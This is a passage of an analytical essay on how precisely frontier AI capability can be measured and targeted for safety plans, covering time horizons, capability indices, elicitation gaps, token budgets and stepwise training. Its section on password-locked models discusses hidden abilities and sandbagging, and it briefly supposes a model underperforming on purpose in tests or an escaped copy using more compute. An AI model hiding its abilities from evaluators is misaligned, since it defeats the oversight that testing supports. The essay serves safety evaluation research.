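The shape of the curve can make a better model score lower. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had kept the original curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply. A developer that fixed careless mistakes in its model could therefore think the model had moved further from the top of the window.

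Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute levels, because all the models face the same tasks. If the human completion times are all too long by the same proportion, every horizon rises by that proportion and the doubling time stays the same. A developer can therefore be more confident that its new model is one doubling above its last than that the model's horizon is 24 hours. This helps if the plan sets its ceiling relative to a model that people have already supervised safely. But some errors affect one model more than others. Excluding the public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5–10% but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

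### What "harder to measure" means

METR's update of 20 November 2026 used new, harder tasks, which let Kinniment and colleagues measure horizons of up to 27 hours, well above the 16 hours at which METR had called its older measurements unreliable. A fair guess at the uncertainty is a factor of two either way, which METR said in March commonly results from the choice of tasks alone. That would put the best model's horizon between about 13 and 54 hours. This range spans 7 months of progress and 10 index points, the full width of the example window.

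METR can shrink the interval by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive to time. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so according to Lee, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. At METR's minimum rate the wages would be only $160,000, so the larger figure assumes much better-paid specialists. Either sum is small for a company that trains leading models. The bigger problem may be finding people and waiting for them to finish, since models improve every few months and a task can become too easy for them before METR has timed anyone on it.

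METR has therefore often relied on guesses about how long tasks take people. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Comparisons with people are also becoming less informative. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model has beaten everyone in the comparison group, the comparison gives only a lower bound on its capability.

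The other difficulty is scoring. METR added tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new test of AI ability for its researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. These two verbal grades show improvement, but they don't provide a scale on which a developer could aim for a level. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

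### How precise an index is

A capability index avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require timing humans and can draw on thousands of questions. If a model scores 50% on a 100-question test with a slope like WeirdML's, the typical error from the choice of questions is 5 percentage points, or about 2.5 index points. Averaging over several such tests would reduce this error.

The measurement becomes much less precise when a test is too easy. At a score of 95% on the same test, the typical error in the score is only about 2 percentage points, but scores rise so slowly with capability there that this error corresponds to nearly 6 index points. Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a score. For its separate indices of maths and software skill, it requires at least two tests on which the model scores between 5% and 95%. A developer whose model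 is better than any before it may have few such tests left.

Adding more questions doesn't remove an error that all the tests share. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, and says there is some evidence that open-weight models are more heavily optimised for benchmarks than closed ones. A developer can avoid training its own model this way, but it would still be comparing the result with other companies' models, whose scores may be inflated.

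### Whether capability is one number

Even a perfectly repeatable index helps developers aim only if "capability level" means something close to one quantity. There is good evidence that it does, at least across ordinary benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across eight benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes no assumptions about training compute or how long tasks take people, yet its scores rise with models' time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks they can complete. A single scale could not fit the benchmarks so well if they measured unrelated skills.

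A scale can rank models correctly and still get the distances between them wrong, which matters because a target window is a distance on the scale. The size of an index point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose to link ability to test scores. That curve treats a rise from 50% to 88% on a test as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 98.2%. On an equally reasonable curve, based on the normal distribution, the second gain is 22% smaller. Neither curve clearly fits the data better, and nothing outside the tests shows which gain is really larger. AI also lacks a theory that defines what the tests should measure. Temperature scales had the same problem, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, until physicists developed a theory of heat that defined what thermometers should measure.

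Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, but treating hours as units of capability gives odd results. Measured in hours, the advance from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) was bigger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings makes more sense, but they aren't all equal either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, most of the increase from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to o1 (40 minutes) was in this range. Above it, difficulty rises at a nearly steady rate with each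 doubling, so doublings are a more consistent measure for current models.

The tests also change along with the models. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models are good at. The acceleration that Epoch AI found that year may come partly from this change in what its index measures. METR's tasks also change in kind, from single software actions at the short end to chains of actions at the longer end, so a small improvement at each step has a larger effect on the longer tasks. If both measures have this flaw, the fact that the index and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024 is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

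The general factor is also least reliable where safety plans most depend on it. Even if one factor explains 80% of the variation, individual scores typically differ from the factor's prediction by about 45% of the overall spread between models. And the factor exists because developers have trained their models in broadly similar ways. A developer that holds back hacking or persuasion while improving research skills, as some plans recommend, is trying to break the correlation that makes a single score informative. Its model's index score could then be accurate but a poor guide to whether the model was safe.

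A model's time horizon can change greatly with the tasks used to measure it, even within software and machine learning. *WeirdML time horizons* reports a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6 on its own machine-learning problems, three times METR's figure. Some of the difference could arise because AI models estimated how long the problems would take humans. For work in general, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of task.

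### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

For the same models at 80% success, Naam found that horizons extrapolated from index scores differed from the companies' internal figures by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the best model on 1 September, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

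The ratios are less alarming than they look because their two sides measure different things. For one thing, the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. METR's measured figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. If the best models' 80% horizon is a tenth of that, as it was for Opus 4.6, it is about 2.7 hours. That is still about 14 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, though the comparison mixes companies and dates, and a different curve could double the 2.7 hours.

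METR and OpenAI may also base their task lengths on different people. METR's task lengths are for people who know little about the project, such as new hires. On some of METR's own maintenance work, its regular engineers were roughly ten times as fast as contractors. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own staff would need, its 12-minute tasks might take METR's contractors about two hours. This difference alone could explain most of the remaining gap.

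Tasks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a request that is impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy. If 15% of internal tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours on those other tasks and β at 0.6, its 80% horizon falls from 2.7 hours to 16 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks were like this, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

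Together, these corrections could more than explain the gap, so Naam's ratios aren't good evidence that METR overstates what models can do on its own tasks. But a fixed correction wouldn't explain why the gap grew between June and October. Staff may have begun handing over messier work as the agents improved, or the agents may be improving more slowly at messy work than at tidy work.

Naam's warning against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of real task an AI can handle is better supported. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index, met the standard it sets for its employees. METR also found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A developer that needs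 a system for real research would have to use tasks like Hong's to set the bottom of its window, and would probably find the system further below that level than the index suggests.

### An alignment researcher in parts

Alignment research contains both kinds of work. Some of it is programming and optimisation with a clear score, and models now usually match or beat skilled people at such tasks. For example, an agent adjusting a training method to make a known failure rarer can check each attempt with a test.

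A project also needs someone to decide which ideas are worth trying and whether a test measures what it is meant to. The METR task closest to this work is designing a test of AI ability, and even the newer models are only borderline at it. A system can therefore be better than people at one part of the job and worse at another.

Measuring research judgement precisely also takes a lot of expert labour. Suppose a model has to choose the better of two research proposals, and it agrees with experts on 60 of 100 pairs. The 95% interval around its score runs from about 50% to 70%, which is barely enough to show that it does better than chance. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about a thousand expert-labelled pairs.

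The experts may also disagree about which proposal is better, so some of the model's "wrong" choices may be defensible. But a developer can't assume that they are, because the plan depends on the system having good judgement where people can't easily check it.

Suppose a developer sets a window from 150 to 160 and its model scores 155 overall. The model could still be at 165 in programming and hacking and at the equivalent of 140 in research judgement, for which no index exists. It would then be too capable for its safeguards but not good enough to choose its own experiments. Further training might improve its judgement, but would probably also make it better at hacking. People could supply the judgement themselves, as Leike suggested they could supply the larger goal, but the work would then go no faster than they can choose between proposals.

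By measuring abilities separately, a developer could at least see the problem. Epoch AI has indices for hacking, maths and software, so a developer could set the top of its window on the hacking index and the bottom on a test of research skill. But each added requirement is another chance to miss. A developer with a 68% chance of meeting each of three limits has a 31% chance of meeting them all if the misses are independent, and closer to 68% if the abilities rise and fall together. A strong general factor would therefore make the window easier to hit, but it would also make it harder to give a system good research judgement without the dangerous skills.

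## Abilities that testing missed and later work brought out

After a model's release, people run the same weights (its trained parameters) with prompts, scaffolds and token budgets that its testers didn't try, and sometimes the model performs far better. A model can therefore score within a capability window in testing and later turn out to be above it, even though its developer has changed nothing.

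### More from the same weights

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level, in which the player must find hidden text called a flag. Google DeepMind reported in early 2024 that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of the puzzles it tried. The team that made the benchmark had reached 40% with GPT-4, and another group later reached 72%. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, then reached 95% (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

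Those scores overstate what better elicitation achieved, because the teams used different models and Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which needed websites no longer available. The results for GPT-4o alone are a better guide. With ten commands per puzzle and a memory of its last five steps, it solved 26 of 85 puzzles, or 30%. Ten attempts at each puzzle raised that to 50%. Palisade then let the model see its full history, installed programs it kept trying to use, and had it write down a thought before each command, which raised the score to 83%. Reaching the final score of 95% took up to five attempts per puzzle and a plan written by a stronger model, o1-preview.

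None of this required much engineering, and no single change was essential. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the improvements from the final agent one at a time, the score never fell below 83%. The agent may have memorized some of the flags, since it got nine right when told to submit them without solving the puzzles. Even so, the increase from 30% to 83% is large. It would correspond to 11 to 31 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index if InterCode-CTF had a slope between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML.

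Users also try things that testers didn't think of. In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers. It isn't clear whether any developer had tried its models on such ciphers before release. If none had, the ability was a surprise because nobody had looked for it, and better prompts or larger budgets on the usual benchmarks wouldn't have revealed it. The solutions may also have come from new models rather than new ways of using old ones, in which case they are weak evidence about the size of elicitation gaps. Solving old ciphers is harmless, but users could find a dangerous ability the same way.

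### Enhancements measured in training compute

Percentage points on different tests are hard to compare, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts gains into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 60% with a new technique, and a model without the technique would need compute *C′* to match that score. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

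Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. The table gives some of them.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools | Over 20 on maths and factual tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches over attempts | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
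| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model missed the loss by 0.2%, equivalent to changing compute by about 10%. A fivefold gain is about 17 times as large on a logarithmic scale. Even if a developer forecasts pretraining almost perfectly, a customer's prompt or scaffold could change the model's performance on a particular task by much more than the forecasting error.

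But the gains apply only to the tasks where someone measured them. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, showed a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also worked from other people's published results, which usually gave only a lower bound, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. The list is also old. Reasoning models now think step by step without being asked, so a tester in 2026 gets much of the gain from step-by-step thinking automatically.

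### Larger token budgets

The best recent measurements concern how much a model may write before the tester stops it, and they come mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far higher token limits than evaluators normally allow. Many older models had soon stopped improving as the limits rose, but models released from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

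Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the rate would reach around 35% at 100 million. In a separate experiment with two simulated networks to attack, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

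AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token limit affects 80% time horizons for hacking tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or about 2.8 doublings.

The gap in months of progress depends on the trend used. AISI had found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the 2.5-million-token limit, which makes the gap 13 months. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling every 3.6 months for METR's mostly software tasks, which makes it 10 months. AISI's trend for the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger token limit. If that means a doubling every 2.9 months, the gap is a little over 8 months.

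Epoch AI's rough conversion puts 2.8 doublings at 14 index points, although it was made for software tasks at 50% success. That is twice the average drift in capability over a year at constant loss, more than ten times the largest effect estimated for Marin's 0.2% loss error, and wider than the 10-point window used as an example so far. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 also spanned 13 months, but that error could be in either direction, whereas a low token limit only makes a model look weaker.

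Token limits matter more for long tasks. AISI found that an agent's token use scales as the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the time horizon.

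The same relationship means that a limit goes out of date. With horizons growing about tenfold a year, testers would have to make the limit 5 to 10 times larger to give next year's models as fair a chance as this year's.

### Where a larger budget helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks outside hacking. The table shows how much the average score rose from the largest budget that evaluators typically use to a larger one.

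| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (work in a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

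The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small mostly because the starting budget was already large. AISI reports that scores on them rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model reached its plateau within the small usual budget. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the models varied widely.

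Part of the gain is also less useful than it looks. Models could submit many answers, and a task counted as solved if any answer was right. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues note that counting only the first or last answer, which may be closer to real use, lowered scores on most benchmarks. The full gain is unlikely on unsolved research problems, because nobody can tell the model whether its answer is right.

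A larger budget seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more money per task raised success on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a benchmark of investigating attacks. In those investigations, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the important clue.

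This unevenness is bad for plans that depend on a capability window. Hacking, which helps set the top of the window, gives an agent quick and reliable feedback, but judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, which helps set the bottom, usually doesn't. If the pattern holds, a developer who gives its AI researchers more tokens narrows the window, because their hacking improves more than the scarce skill of research judgement. AISI has tested this pattern on only a few kinds of task, not including research judgement.

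### Time limits and faulty marking

A test can also miss ability if its time limit is too short or it rejects good answers. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined both problems in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks. At the usual time limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. When the time limit was 32 times as long, most of that difference disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the difference shrank from 30 points to 5. The models could do the tasks with either scaffold but were slower with Terminus-2.

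Buchanan and colleagues also found faults in 28 of the tasks, even though people had reviewed them carefully before release. On five tasks, the marking program had been rejecting valid solutions, and repairs raised the pass rates from 15% or less to over 50%. Some agents' total scores rose by more than 10 points. Rejecting valid solutions lowers strong models' scores most, because a model has to solve a task before the program can wrongly fail it. The two weakest agents in the comparison scored slightly lower after the repairs, some of which removed credit for answers that shouldn't have passed.

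A developer using the original test would have underestimated how capable its best models were and how far they surpassed weaker ones. Both mistakes make it harder to notice when a model has exceeded its target capability level.

### Models with a known hidden ability

A tester who finds more ability in an ordinary model can't tell how much remains hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with the password.

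Fine-tuning on good examples brought back most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single worked example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each one carries less information. The ability also came back on subjects that the examples didn't cover, even when the researchers had locked those subjects with a different password.

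The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a test in which Anthropic tried to bring out dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Nobody could write good enough examples for a system better than any person at alignment research.

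The alternative is reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise good answers. One version had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. It recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and explaining bugs. It did worse on maths, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at maths, so it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

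In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built a second, hardened kind of locked model by also changing its internal activity when the password was missing. Good prompts recovered the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on the hardened kind on a programming task. They recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester has the access to do it. Researchers still use both kinds of model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), writing the beginning of the model's answer for it recovered part of the suppressed ability without training.

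These experiments are encouraging for a developer that can fine-tune its own model and has good examples, but outside testers often have neither the access nor the examples. Natural gaps may also be harder to close than artificial ones, since the locked models had been trained specifically in the ability that the researchers then looked for. In a small experiment with models that had learned the lock from the start of training, unlocking them to the same extent took two to four times as many examples. Fine-tuning also can't show what a model would do with tools or a scaffold that nobody has built yet. And a model might underperform on purpose during a test, in which case testers couldn't tell from the score how far it was below the model's real ability.

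### Why the error runs one way

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to ask. A test therefore gives a lower bound. The elicitation gap is

G = C(best method anyone finds) − C(best method the testers tried) ≥ 0

where C is the capability a method brings out. Later users can go back to the testers' method whenever theirs is worse, so G can't be negative. It can only stay the same or grow as people try more methods.

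Measurement error can make individual scores too high, but more questions or better marking can often reduce this error. However, repeating a test a thousand times with the same weak scaffold gives a precise score that is still too low.

Abilities that testing misses make a model's score too low, which can greatly raise the chance that the model is above its target window. If a model tests exactly in the middle of a 10-point window, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the figure estimated for METR's result on Opus 4.6, the chance that the model is really above the window is 14%. If better elicitation would also add 5 points, the chance rises to 50%.

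### Whether the gap is shrinking

Developers now work much harder at elicitation than in 2023, and they train models to plan, use tools and correct mistakes without help. On this view, the dramatic cases date from a period when a few better prompts could nearly triple a score.

Recent evidence on scaffolds mostly agrees. In February, METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the heavily engineered scaffolds from Anthropic and OpenAI. It drew thousands of random samples from the results and checked which scaffold gave the longer time horizon in each. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified also fell from nearly 30 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 6 by January 2026.

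The 20-point difference that Buchanan and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 is an apparent counterexample that came mostly from a tight time limit. Scaffolds therefore still matter, but less when testers have more time.

METR also raised Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems to, because METR's smaller limit was already more than three times AISI's 2.5 million, and Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of only about five hours. The best models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Under the relationship AISI found, tasks of that length need 3 to 5 times as many tokens as five-hour ones, so a limit that was ample in February could be too low by November.

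In AISI's data, the gap between horizons measured with small and large token budgets is growing. If horizons double every 4.7 months with the small budget and every 2.9 months with the large one, the ratio between them nearly triples in a year. The change is milder across individual models. The larger budget raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of 6, compared with 7 for the best model. Newer models seem to gain more from a large budget, but two ratios that close are not much evidence about how fast the gap is widening.

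Closing this gap is also cheap. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its hacking set would cost around $3,550, which is trivial for a company that trains leading models.

AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because its tests are too easy. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The low limit also keeps scores comparable from one model to the next, but AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. A developer can rely on such a score to track progress, but one that uses it to decide whether a model is below a ceiling could be wrong by about a year of progress.

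### A margin below the ceiling

Because tests understate ability, a developer needs to stop below the highest capability level it could handle. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start below the level thought to be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes leaving "buffer room" for better techniques and treating test results as valid only for a limited time, but it gives no figure for the size of the buffer.

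The size of the margin for missed abilities should depend on how much later elicitation has added in the past and how much that varied. Suppose a developer retests its older models a year after release and finds that better methods added 4 index points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If these gains follow a bell curve, a margin of 4 + 1.645 × 3, or 8.9 points, would cover 95% of them. That leaves 1.1 points of a 10-point window to aim at. If the targeting error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of landing in that remaining range is about 9%, compared with 68% for the full window.

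If more thorough elicitation before release halves both the average gap and its variation, the margin falls to 4.5 points and the chance of a hit rises to 42%. In this example, that helps the plan more than predicting the pretraining loss perfectly could.

Better elicitation also makes a model more useful, so one that tests just below the bottom of the window might turn out to be useful enough. But a developer can plan only on the usefulness it can bring out itself, while the danger depends on what anyone with access may bring out later, so the margin has to be subtracted from the top of the window.

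The right amount of testing effort also depends on who might use the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching tests to what realistic attackers could achieve with their money and skills. It also recommends testing a version with few refusals, since attackers may get past the model's safety training. In the safety plans considered here, the model would mostly work inside the company, where the public couldn't experiment with it and find unexpected abilities. But the company could still find them itself, because it would run thousands of copies for months with far more computing power than any test allowed.

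A developer can reduce part of this risk by running the model only under conditions the developer has tested, such as the same scaffold and the same number of tokens per task. The top of the window then depends on the model's ability under those limits. But the limits work only while the developer controls the weights. A thief or an escaped copy of the model could use any scaffold and as many tokens as it could pay for, so the margin for those cases has to assume much better elicitation.

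Nobody yet has the record of re-tests needed to set these margins properly. In a 2025 call for proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy sought research on how to measure and predict the gains from new prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. It also asked which advances should lead a developer to retest a released model, and how the developer would know that such an advance had happened.

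## Approaching a target in steps and correcting on the way

A developer that trains a model a little at a time, tests it after each step, and stops near the limit doesn't need an accurate forecast of the finished model. It only needs to know how capable the latest model is and how much more capable the next step could make it. This is the main response to the poor record of capability forecasts, and it is a good one if the steps are small and the tests are accurate.

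### Testing along the way

A developer can test checkpoints of a pretraining run, pause between rounds of reinforcement learning, or train a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last. Before starting, it sets a lower level, the score at which it can be confident that the model is good enough for the job, and an alert level, the score at which one more step might take the model above its capability window. If a model reaches the alert level, the developer stops training. It can then use that model, resume training in smaller steps, or improve its safeguards, which raises the top of the window.

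Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to testing for dangerous abilities each time effective compute had grown fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer so that training could continue during the tests. A fourfold step leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey had gains worth more than a fivefold increase in compute on the tasks where they were measured, so one good scaffold could have exceeded the rest of the buffer.

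Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining are awkward to test. A pretrained model hasn't learned to reason at length or use tools. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint saved earlier looks weaker than it would if the run had finished there. A developer can deal with both problems by copying the checkpoint, lowering the copy's learning rate as it trains further, post-training it like the final model, and testing the result. But this takes time and compute, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the copy's post-training.

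### How small the steps have to be

Suppose the window runs from B to T on a capability index, so its width *w* is T − B. Let *s* be the largest gain that a single step could bring, *m* the largest measurement error in either direction, and *g* the most that later elicitation could add. The model has to be useful with the developer's current elicitation methods and remain safe if better ones are found.

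A score can be too high by *m*, so the developer can be sure that the model is useful only if it scores at least B + *m*. To find the alert level A, consider a model that scores just below it. The model may really be at A + *m*. One more step could take it to A + *m* + *s*, and better elicitation could take it to A + *m* + *s* + *g*. That must not be above T, so

A = T − *s* − *m* − *g*

The developer needs a model that is certainly useful before it has to stop. B + *m* therefore can't be higher than A, which gives

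*s* + 2*m* + *g* ≤ *w*

The window has to be at least as wide as one step, the full range of measurement error, and the elicitation gap combined. Otherwise, the developer can reach a point where its current model may be too weak and its next one may be too strong.

If training continues during the tests, *s* also has to include the progress made in that time. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's internal index at 27 to 29 points a year. At the higher rate, a two-week test adds 1.1 points to the step.

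### Anthropic's last three internal models

机器之心 reports that Anthropic had unreleased models in August, September and November 2026 that scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the company's internal index, which are steps of 6.0 and 4.5 points. Anthropic may have tested other versions in between, so it may be able to take smaller steps than these.

The closest published figure for measurement error is the interval Epoch AI gives for Gemini 3 Pro on the public index. The model scores 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, or about 7 points. Anthropic's version of the index may be more or less precise, though dprkay describes the error bars on METR's chart of it as very big.

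The table adds these figures to several allowances for abilities that testing misses. Two allowances are margins from the last section's example: 4.5 points for a developer with more thorough elicitation and 8.9 points for one with less. The 14-point allowance is the effect of a tight token limit on AISI's hacking tasks, using Epoch AI's rough conversion.

| Allowance for missed abilities | Window needed for a 6.0-point step | Window needed for a 4.5-point step |
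|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 points | 11.3 points |
| 4.5 points | 17.3 points | 15.8 points |
| 8.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.2 points |
| 14 points | 26.8 points | 25.3 points |

With a 5-point window, the 6.0-point step could carry a model from below the bottom to above the top. A 10-point window is also too narrow for either step, even if testers miss nothing. A 15-point window is wide enough for the larger step only if missed abilities add no more than about 2 points. A 20-point window is wide enough for both steps with thorough elicitation, and a 25-point window is wide enough with the less thorough elicitation.

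Smaller steps are possible. Two models on METR's chart each share a date with a released model and differ from it by 1.6 to 1.7 points, and dprkay infers that each pair consists of checkpoints of one pretrained model. With steps of 1.7 points, the required window shrinks to 8.5 points plus the allowance for missed abilities, so a 10-point window would work if that allowance were below 1.5 points. Even smaller steps would hardly help, because measurement error accounts for most of the remaining width, and the developer would need better tests to reduce it.

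The condition is strict because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Suppose instead that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what the Gemini interval suggests, and that each step is 6 points. If there are no missed abilities, a developer that stops at the first model to score 2 points above the bottom of a 10-point window has about a 94% chance of landing in the window, compared with 68% for a single attempt with a targeting error of 5 points. But if later elicitation adds 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, the chance falls to about 64%, even after the developer lowers its stopping score to allow for this.

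The developer has to choose a value for *s* in all these calculations before taking the step. It can estimate *s* from past steps, but the estimate can be wrong, as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview showed. Moving in steps therefore replaces one long forecast with a series of short ones. Short forecasts are much more reliable, as the backtests on loss and test scores showed, but they can still fail when the developer adopts a new training method. The developer could try the method on a smaller model first, but it would have to assume that the method helps the larger model by about the same amount.

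### Lowering a model's ability

If a step goes too far, the most exact correction is to go back to the saved checkpoint from the previous step, because the developer already knows its score and has experience using it. If that model was too weak for the job, the developer can try a shorter step from it.

Planning a smaller model is less exact because the developer can forecast its pretraining loss well, but still has to forecast what post-training will add. A smaller model may also behave worse, as the smallest did in Anthropic's comparison of four Claude models.

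Less post-training can make a model much less capable, as the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests. A developer can pause between rounds of reinforcement learning to test the model, which gives it fairly fine control over capability. But the reduction may not last if someone steals the weights. Post-training can cost much less than pretraining, as it probably did for o1, so a thief could restore much of the missing ability for a small fraction of what the developer spent.

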